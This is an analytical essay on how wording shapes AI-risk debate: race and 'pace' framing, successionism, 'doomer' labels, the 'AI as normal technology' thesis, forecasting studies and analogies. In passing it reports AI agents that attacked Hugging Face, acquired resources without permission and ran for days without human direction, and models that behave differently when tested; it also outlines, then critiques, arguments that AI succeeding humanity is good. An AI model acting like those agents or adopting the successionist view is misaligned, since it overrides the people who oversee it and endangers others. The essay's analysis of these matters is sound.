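In a running race, one runner benefits when another falls. Much of the competition between the United States and China works the same way, such as chip sales or military uses of AI. Loss of control is different, because an AI system that neither government could stop would threaten both. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made this argument at the same General Assembly. The Independent News' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at UN General Assembly* quotes his reminder that Cold War rivals "came to recognise the need to manage shared existential risks".

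The metaphor of a two-runner race also leaves out most of the people affected, because other countries appear in it only as spectators. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the assembly that he didn't want anyone to become "the vassal of one of the great powers", and proposed that other countries pool their money to build their own model. Before the meeting began, leaders of more than 20 countries had asked for binding safety measures.

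#### A finish line

Trump told the guests at the White House that there would be a winner and a loser and "probably" no second place. This is wrong for most of what AI does. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic program two years after another hospital still gets the benefit. Being first wasn't decisive with nuclear weapons either. The United States tested its bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union still gained a great deal by testing one in 1949.

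The race would have a finish line if the first superintelligence could improve itself so quickly that nobody ever caught up. Bostrom took that possibility seriously, and it is the best argument that only first place counts. But anyone who uses it to justify hurrying is also assuming the conditions in which losing control is most likely, because a system that outruns every rival within weeks leaves its makers only weeks to notice and correct a mistake in its goals.

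#### The cost of delay

A runner who stops to tie a shoelace loses ground and gains little. Whether a country that stops to make AI safer is in the same position depends on how careful its rival is and whether the rival stops too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leading country has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first. If it hurries, its system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The rival's system has a 20 percent chance. The overall risk is

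0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

Now suppose the leader spends a year on safety, which halves the danger from its own system but cuts its chance of finishing first to 60 percent:

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

A year's delay has reduced the risk by a single percentage point and doubled the chance that the rival wins. Few governments would accept that, and the people who think the rivalry is real are right to say so. If the rival's system had a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the delay would achieve nothing at all. But if both countries slow down and both halve their risks, the order of finishing stays the same and the result is

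0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%.

The disagreement about delay is mostly about whether an agreement is possible and whether each side could check that the other was keeping it. Calling AI development a race assumes that there will be no agreement, because runners don't negotiate. The dialogue between the United States and China is some evidence that the two countries might negotiate, although a channel for reporting incidents is much less than an agreement to slow down.

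Researchers could test whether the word "race" has this effect on the public by having half the participants in a survey experiment read about a "race" and half about "competition". They should ask both whether the United States should seek a treaty and whether China would keep one, because readers may infer from "race" that China can't be trusted.

### From "pause" to "pace"

The people who want to slow AI down have also changed their vocabulary. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't pause quickly, but it explicitly did not ask for a halt to AI development in general.

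By 2026 the favoured word was "pace". An open letter in July was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation became public, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that month that he had proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate on how quickly it advances, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did.

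A pause is easy to recognise. Either a lab is training a model above the threshold or it isn't, and after six months everyone can see whether the labs complied. But the word draws attention to the stopping and says nothing about what should happen before work resumes, which left the letter open to the objection that six months later the world would be in the same position. (The letter did ask the labs to use the time to develop shared safety protocols.)

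"Pace" has the opposite strengths, because it suggests continued movement at a chosen speed, so a company can endorse it without closing anything down. It also fits the race metaphor, since distance runners have to pace themselves to win. But almost any speed counts as a pace. A company that trained its next model in eleven months instead of ten could claim to be pacing itself, and nobody could say it was wrong unless the industry had already agreed on a specific speed.

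The proposals changed along with the word. Amodei's proposal drops the 2023 letter's fixed date, its threshold and its demand that everyone stop at once, and adds evaluators with access to what a company is doing. The letter's six-month pause didn't depend on such evaluators, but any agreement on speed would need them to be credible. Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the evaluators can do when they find something alarming. If they can only write a report, a company can be fully open about its work and still go too fast.

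Altman, who had not signed the pause letter, agreed in September 2026 that "we need to pace the frontier" and matched the commitment on evaluators. He may have agreed because "pace" is milder than "pause", but any of three other differences could also explain it: the proposal itself was different, it came from a competitor who had already accepted it, and his own company's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer.

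Opponents of slowing down prefer the word "brakes". CBS News reported that Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". By then, the people he was answering mostly talked about pace, and "brakes" makes their proposal sound like an emergency stop. The metaphor doesn't support his side very well, because a fast car needs brakes.

### AI as humanity's successor

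Trump wants Americans to own superintelligence, while a smaller group welcomes the prospect that nobody will own it. They expect AI to replace humans as the most capable and powerful beings on Earth, and think this would be natural or even good. Their celebration is purer than Trump's because they often accept the forecast that frightens other people.

The idea is older than the current AI industry. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and looked forward to their inheriting the future. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that the Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of being "speciesist" for siding with humans.

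Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made the argument most clearly in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organisation can speak for all of humanity and decide how the world should be run. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to technologically enhanced humans, is inevitable. He added that people could choose to see such machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

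Each step is open to question. The first, like the race metaphor, assumes that people can't agree to stop, but countries have agreed to restrict some technologies, including biological weapons and human cloning, with mixed success. The last step isn't certain either. Scientists are not generally richer or more powerful than politicians, though a gap in intelligence as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees might have a different effect. Even a sound argument that something will happen doesn't show that it would be good, and people can still try to delay it, as they do with death.

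The part of the case that approves of AI replacing us depends heavily on metaphor. "Offspring" suggests that the newcomers will share something with us, that we ought to make room for them, and that objecting would be selfish. "Succession" comes from thrones and estates, where an heir takes over lawfully, usually after the previous holder has died of an unrelated cause. Neither word fits an AI system that takes power against people's will, and neither settles whether such a system would have any experiences, without which it could not enjoy the civilisation it took over.

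In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, tries to explain why such ideas spread. He argues that it is painful to believe AI may destroy what one loves, especially for people whose job is to build it. An ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that tension without requiring anyone to stop work or deny the danger. Kulveit therefore expects such ideologies to do well as AI advances, whatever their merits, and to draw on already popular material, such as stories about parents and children or about humanity's faults.

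This could plausibly explain how someone goes from fearing superintelligence to welcoming it without changing their beliefs about how powerful it will be. Kulveit describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how many people have changed their minds this way. Guilt about working on chatbots can't explain Moravec's view, because he published his book long before anyone could have felt it. The explanation also can't show that successionists are wrong, because a comforting belief may be true. To find out whether people who welcome a successor are persuaded by the comfort or the argument, one could ask whether they would still welcome it if it felt nothing, or if it killed the people alive at the time. Those who say no to both would want someone to check, before a successor is built, that it would have feelings and wouldn't kill those people.

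## What happens when opponents compare claims

Critics use "accelerationist" both for people who would welcome a machine successor and for people who only want their own country to build superintelligence before its rivals. The usual insult for these critics is "doomer". A listener who accepts either label may never find out what the person being labeled believes.

### Doomers, decels and accelerationists

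"Doomer" is older than the current argument about AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about dwindling oil supplies used it for those who expected industrial society to collapse. Around 2018 it became the name of a cartoon character on the message board 4chan, a young man who has given up on the future. By 2023 it was a common name for anyone who fears that AI will cause human extinction. The older meanings involve despair, so the word poorly describes people who write open letters, propose treaties and lobby Congress.

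The word also covers people who disagree about a lot. Nate Soares thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die, and he wants governments to prevent it. Evan Hubinger estimates the risk at more than 10 percent but works for Anthropic. An argument that extinction is far from certain would count against Soares's view but not Hubinger's.

"Decel", short for "decelerationist", comes from effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. The word also fits someone who doesn't fear extinction but wants to slow AI down to protect jobs. Members of the movement chose "accelerationist" for themselves, but critics also apply it to people who want speed for quite different reasons, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants America to lead for the sake of safety.

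### What insults do to readers

The closest experimental evidence on insults concerns nanotechnology. In *The “Nasty Effect”* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues tested whether rude online comments affect people who only read them. They had 1,183 Americans read a neutral blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill bacteria, followed by reader comments. All participants saw the same points for and against, but for half of them the comments included insults, such as calling anyone who couldn't see the benefits an idiot.

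The insults widened the gap in perceived risk between readers who already supported nanotechnology and those who didn't, and between more and less religious readers. They did not change how worried readers were on average. In a press release from UW–Madison's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, Anderson explained that people often judge an unfamiliar issue by a value they already hold, such as religiosity or deference to science.

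This looks like a wording effect, since the arguments were the same, though readers may also have inferred from the rudeness that the technology was more controversial than they had thought. Effects that appear only in subgroups especially need independent replication, because researchers can split a sample in many ways. The effect of rudeness may also be weaker for AI, which most Americans now know far better than they knew nanosilver.

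If it does apply to AI, calling someone a doomer would make worried readers more worried and unworried readers less so. An experiment that compared only average answers would miss this, because the two shifts would cancel out. Researchers testing the word's effect should ask participants what they think of AI before showing them the word.

### The case for "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have tried to offer a frame that belongs to neither camp. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject both hopeful and frightening visions that treat it as "akin to a separate species". They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

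"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as a tool that people are adopting more slowly than headlines suggest. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

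The prediction is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly. Someone has to turn a method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to adapt to it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important thing is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, not intelligence. Other researchers mostly try to make sure that a very powerful system will have good goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent a very capable system from becoming powerful. They would keep people in control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs.

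A reader can accept the description but doubt the prediction. Factories took decades to reorganise because people had to work out how, and an AI system that could work this out might shorten the delay. A reader can also agree that the economy will change slowly but reject the prescription, because one system could do great damage before most businesses had adopted it. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, and Narayanan and Kapoor later admitted that they had neglected this kind of risk.

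They accept that their thesis divides in this way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up from September 2025, says that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept only one set. It also warns that mixing their view with the belief in imminent superintelligence risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The warning is fair for somebody who expects both slow adoption and an economy run by machines in 2030, but it doesn't apply to somebody who expects slow adoption and wants strict precautions in laboratories.

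#### Objections to the name and the thesis

Some readers of "AI as Normal Technology" took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects that nobody can foresee. They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have signalled their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. "Normal" is an odd word for the future they describe, in which people spend a growing share of their work supervising AI.

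The name "AI as Normal Technology" seems to have misled supporters too. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many people found the model disappointing. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that change would be slow even if capabilities advanced rapidly, so the model's quality was no reason to agree or disagree with them.

Their thesis also varies in strength. The guide describes its core claim as very weak, almost a tautology to many readers. This claim is that a long chain of causes connects better AI to changes in society, which gives people many chances to intervene. The guide also makes a stronger claim, that controlling AI without giving it the right goals doesn't "even seem particularly hard". The weak claim doesn't support the stronger one, because people may have many chances to intervene and still fail to control a system that is better than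 they are at finding flaws in software.

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that control is enough without alignment. He also objects to giving "speculative" risks a low priority. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) makes a simpler objection, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports this to some extent, since METR had to work out the agents' motives largely from their notes. Unknowability is a stronger objection to the comparison with electricity than to Narayanan and Kapoor's policy, because they want institutions that can cope with surprises.

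Part of the argument with Alexander was about the word "human". Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "human ability" to mean what trained people can do with their tools, which improves as the tools do. A fair test of forecasting would compare an AI system with a trained team using simple software, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as simple. For persuasion, they would have to agree on what counts as acting against one's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think talking somebody into giving £20 to charity is a good test, because people often do that anyway.

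### Eleven points of agreement

Two weeks before the Princeton essay appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for claims about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then drafted a joint statement and revised it with Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen and two of Larsen's co-authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

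*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points on which the two sides agree. It uses "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The table groups the points of agreement by subject and shows what the two sides still dispute.

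| Subject | Agreed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology and spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within ten years | It would not be normal | Whether laboratories could build it without slow learning from the real world |
| Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores say about real work |
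| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029 | Whether such flaws will last much more than ten years |
| Overall importance | At least as great as the internet's | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
| Alignment | Unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would cause an explosion in ability or meet outside limits |
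| Critical systems | Current AI should not control them by itself | Whether people might safely hand over control later |
| Openness | Companies should disclose safety measures and accept independent audits | No dispute recorded |
| Government | It needs its own technical experts | No dispute recorded |
| Use in the economy | Wider use is generally good | No dispute recorded |

Some of this agreement comes from careful wording. Both sides can say that AI is normal before strong AGI and abnormal afterwards because that claim includes no date for strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon. Several other forecasts are easy to accept because they describe something only as possible or not very surprising.

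Two shared expectations already look doubtful. The statement says that AI will not be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI, but eight months later the agents at OpenAI coordinated an attack over several days without human direction. It also says that AI will probably not be discovering new science independently by early 2029. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. That counts against the forecast, unless "science" excludes mathematics or "independently" excludes working on a problem assigned by people.

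The agreement on policy is more valuable, because it doesn't depend on who is right about dates. Both sides want stronger protection for whistleblowers and independent audits of systems during and after training. They also agree that safety tests often miss misalignment, so companies need safeguards that work even when a system has the wrong goals. A legislator could support all of these measures without deciding whether AI is a normal technology.

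### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The most thorough attempt to make opponents compare claims took place in April and May 2023. It followed a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, discussed threats to humanity for four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group changed the other's estimates much.

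Some observers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this by bringing together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the discussion became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

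The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI took power but left most people alive would not count, so the estimates are not comparable with those from the Harvard event, where the question included disempowerment.

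| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (thinking only) | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
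| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

After eight weeks, the groups were still far apart. By Bayes's rule, to move from 0.12 to 20 percent, a skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded, not because of anything a skeptic had said. One went from 60 to 30 percent partly because the danger had become a subject of public debate, and mentioned a public statement by leading figures. This was probably the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published the day before the project ended, so a warning meant to alarm the public may have helped lower a concerned participant's estimate.

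When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave largely the same answers, so ignorance of each other's arguments doesn't explain the gap. Skeptics could explain that alignment is technically difficult and that competition discourages caution, and concerned participants could explain that killing everyone is hard and that long theoretical arguments about the future are often wrong. However, the skeptics' summaries left out the concerned participants' argument that survival would itself require many things to go right.

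#### Looking for a question that would settle it

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions that might change people's estimates of extinction risk and would mostly have an answer by 2030. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer study. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely they would then consider extinction.

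The arithmetic limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind, because the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the old one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25 percent who sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring development. The estimate would fall to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't:

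0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

In the same way, a skeptic at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever rising to 1 percent.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make skeptics more worried, and the concerned group would be reassured if AI progressed for years without one. But participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. AI's effects on the economy over the next few years, which people often argue about, hardly mattered to either group's view of extinction risk.

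Skeptics and concerned participants disagreed mostly about the more distant future. They differed over when AI will far surpass humans in everything, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

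Some of the gap may also come from asking for a single number. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) describes a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Someone who counts only what has been established will give the low figure, while someone who counts everything that hasn't been ruled out will give the high one. Asking for both figures would show how much of the disagreement is about AI and how much is about how to handle uncertainty.

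#### What has happened since

These forecasts are now more than three years old, and some of the events they covered have happened. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected that in 2035 AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Specialists expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters were off by about ten years and the specialists by about five. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how quickly AI will improve, but it is weak evidence about whether improved AI would kill everyone.

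One concerned participant had lowered an estimate because regulation in Europe and the United States seemed likely. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but by late 2026 the US government had reached only a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

The Hugging Face breach is relevant to the question about METR but doesn't settle it. The agents acquired resources without permission, but they didn't copy themselves elsewhere or prevent staff from stopping them. Skeptics had said that real demonstrations of AI seeking power would persuade them more than theory. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they have changed their views in response to the kind of evidence they named in advance.

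### Clearer disagreement, little convergence

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record probably isn't good enough. However, the superforecasters' record comes mostly from political questions that took less than two years to settle. The same reader suspected, perhaps rightly, that concerned participants had more to lose by changing their minds, since their view makes their own work extremely important. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because the historical record counts against the prediction.

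The design also makes the result hard to generalise. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly, and with only 11 on each side, one or two people changing their minds could shift a group's median. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, also helped choose the concerned group. Only the skeptics had a reading list of the other side's arguments, though their views changed less than the concerned group's.

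Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent said it was complicated, often because both sides had learned when each theory worked.

Structured exchanges showed how little the labels revealed about people's views. Several "skeptics" objected to that label because they were worried about AI too, and one called a 1 percent risk high. Another, whom opponents in most online arguments would call a doomer, saw no reason for policy to depend on whether AI had a 1 percent or a 25 percent chance of killing 60 percent of humanity, since both were "too damn high".

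## How to choose words for a careful debate

The participants in these projects had moderators, weeks of time and instructions to summarise each other's views. People who write about AI risk for strangers have none of that, but they can still choose words that make clear which claim is in dispute. Early on, they have to decide whether to compare AI with something else.

### The argument over analogies

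Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks people should largely stop relying on analogies when they argue about AI risk. The examples he collected include a superior alien species, the sorcerer's apprentice, an engineered virus and a baby chimpanzee. He complains that people offer and accept such comparisons as evidence, although the comparisons establish almost nothing about how AI systems work.

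Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, compared training an AI to raising a chimpanzee or a lion cub, which can be charming when young and still maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't pick a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a careful upbringing doesn't guarantee a safe adult, but it can't show how likely an AI is to turn on its makers. If people who fear AI choose the chimpanzee and those who don't fear it choose the retriever, regardless of what AI is really like, listeners learn only how the speaker feels about AI.

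Historical precedents have the same weakness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths that AI progress could take by 2030 and gives a precedent for each. Passenger aircraft speeds rose for 30 years and then stopped rising, antibiotic discoveries slowed after a golden era, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster and faster. All four happened, so a precedent alone is no reason to expect one path rather than another. The report rightly uses the precedents only as illustrations.

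The computer scientist Boaz Barak likes metaphors and uses them in his teaching, but he argues that no single one captures AI. His best example is the stochastic parrot. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and researchers summarise its errors in a number called the loss. The probability it typically gives to the correct token is

probability = e^(−loss).

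Barak applied the "parrot" metaphor to two versions of GPT-3, a 2020 model. The smaller had a loss of 1.97 and the larger 1.73, which correspond to giving the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent and 17.7 percent. The larger version was only slightly better at predicting text, but it got 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9.2 percent for the smaller one. "Parrot" describes what the training rewards but wouldn't lead a reader to expect the jump in arithmetic. Barak prefers "this aspect of AI is like X" to "AI is like X".

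Defenders of analogies reply that nobody can explain an unfamiliar thing without comparing it to a familiar one. Making Science Public describes metaphors as a way to make new things familiar, and the history of computing supports this. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations for a living, and in 1936 Alan Turing modelled his abstract computing machine on such a person writing symbols on squared paper. The comparison helped him find a precise definition, and his proofs then relied only on that definition.

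Barnett's alternative also involves comparison. He called his expectations of AI a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but a reader objected that this is also reasoning by analogy and that the reasoning is harder to see. The reader has a point, because extending a trend means assuming that the future will resemble the past and choosing which trend to extend, just as Cotra had to choose an animal.

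Barnett is right that an analogy can't replace an argument, and his critics are right that it can help explain one. To check whether an analogy is explaining an argument or replacing it, a writer can delete it and see whether the remaining reasons still support the conclusion. Turing's did, so his analogy was only helping readers to follow. If no reasons remain, the writer hasn't made an argument.

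### Nuclear weapons, one feature at a time

Geoffrey Hinton has compared AI with nuclear weapons to make the single point that everyone would lose if AI took over, as they would in a nuclear war. Other people extend the comparison much further, including to arms races, deterrence and international inspectors. The table covers the main features separately. The facts about AI come mostly from Bengio and colleagues.

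| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loss | A large war would devastate both sides | A system that nobody could control would threaten its makers too | Yes |
| Overlapping uses | The same plants can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs | A program that writes useful software can also write malware | Yes |
| Scarce ingredients | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, and hundreds of millions of dollars to build a leading system from scratch | Partly |
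| Copying | A state must build each warhead separately | Anyone who has a model's files can copy them, and a developer can't recall them after publication | No |
| Ordinary use | Governments hope never to use them | At least 700 million people use leading systems every week | No |
| Inspection | A warhead doesn't react to an inspector | Some models behave differently when they detect a test | No |
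| Evidence of harm | Two destroyed cities and many test explosions | Incidents, laboratory studies and theory, but no catastrophe | No |
| Greatest possible damage | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | Some experts think extinction is plausible and others don't | Unknown |
| Attack and defence | Missiles are hard to stop | It is unclear whether AI will help hackers or defenders more | Unknown |
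| Checking an agreement | Inspectors can account for the material | Large data centres are hard to hide, but developers need less computing power each year | Unknown |

The table can help readers judge a specific proposal, such as an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors track nuclear material, which works because the material is scarce and essential for a bomb. The largest AI training runs also need a scarce resource, electricity. Bengio and colleagues expect them to use 4 to 16 gigawatts of power in 2030, enough for millions of American homes.

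The difficulty is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of somewhere between two and six each year. Suppose that it falls by a factor of three and that governments ban training above a fixed amount of computing power. After four years, a developer could match a banned model with

1 ÷ 3⁴ = 1/81

of the power, and stay well within the limit. The uranium a bomb needs doesn't shrink by two thirds every year. An AI agency would therefore have to keep lowering its limit or examine the models themselves, and some models behave differently during an examination. The comparison gives governments a reason to monitor large data centres, but no reason to think that monitoring them would be enough.

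Deterrence carries over even less well. A threat of retaliation may stop a government from launching missiles on purpose, but it can't stop a company from losing control of its own AI system.

### A procedure

Not every sentence about AI risk deserves a ten-row table. For most, a writer can go through six shorter steps.

1. State the claim without the metaphor. The columnist Ezra Klein compared AI development to casting spells and wrote that the coders "have no idea what will stumble through the portal". Without the magic, this becomes a claim that developers can't fully predict how a model will behave after training. Bengio and colleagues say much the same, so the claim is well supported. If nothing is left once the metaphor has gone, the writer had no claim to defend.

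2. Say which features the comparison carries, because otherwise readers will choose for themselves. A writer who wants to keep the portal should add that it stands for unpredictability and not for a hostile creature from another world. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so the second idea needs an argument of its own.

3. Separate description, forecast and recommendation. "AI agents are out of control and companies must stop building them" combines all three. The description is that agents have attacked other companies' systems, the forecast is that later agents will be harder to stop, and the recommendation is to halt development. Each needs different evidence. A description also needs a date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents reliably fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents kept up an attack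 for days.

4. Give a probability with its conditions and its source. An estimate that assumes companies continue unimpeded can't be compared with one that assumes nothing. It also matters who made it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Perhaps the arguments worry people who learn them, or perhaps worried people are more likely to go and learn them. Either way, "experts think" means little until the reader knows which experts.

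5. Keep motive apart from argument. In *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argues that companies have strong incentives to market their products as intelligent, and that this encourages the misconception that AI is beyond human control. The first point is about what companies gain and the second is about what the systems can do. A company could exaggerate for profit and also have a system that its staff can't reliably control, so a critic needs separate evidence for each.

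6. Describe opponents in terms they would accept. Somebody who read only Barnett's attack on frightening analogies might call him an optimist who thinks AI is safe. In fact he expects AI systems to fit into human society gradually, under growing oversight, and says that plenty could still go wrong. A reply to the imaginary optimist would leave his actual view untouched. The simplest check is to show the description to the person, or to somebody who agrees with them, before publishing it.

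### "Likely", "plausible" and numbers

Climate scientists have worked for longer than AI researchers on how to put uncertainty into words. In 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, issued guidance to its report writers with two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence. On the first, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, and "unlikely" at most 33 percent. *ClimateX* (2023) explains that the confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, which depend on how much good evidence there is and how far scientists agree.

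Likelihood and confidence scales measure different things. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and we can be very confident in that figure. An estimate that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction may deserve very low confidence, because there is little direct evidence. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review, warns that combining the scales can confuse readers, especially when low confidence accompanies a very high or very low probability. Someone who reads that a disaster is "very unlikely (low confidence)" may feel reassured and not realize that the estimate could be badly wrong. It is clearer to write that the best estimate is 5 percent and that the evidence is too weak to exclude a much higher or lower figure.

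The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people understand probability words such as "very likely" by showing them sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probability was intended. Readers' answers varied a great deal and tended to be closer to 50 percent than the official definitions. Giving readers the table of definitions didn't solve the problem, but printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90 percent)", brought their answers closer to the intended meaning.

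This habit is easy to copy, and it matters more for AI risk than for most subjects. A writer who calls extinction "unlikely" may mean one chance in four or one in a thousand, and most people would want very different policies in the two cases.

Bengio and colleagues handle uncertainty by listing gaps in the evidence, saying where experts disagree, and calling all four of their paths to 2030 "plausible" without assigning probabilities. "Plausible" is honest, since they found little agreement on which path is most likely, but it doesn't help a government decide how to divide its attention. A reader might give each path a 25 percent chance simply because there are four, but the evidence doesn't support that.

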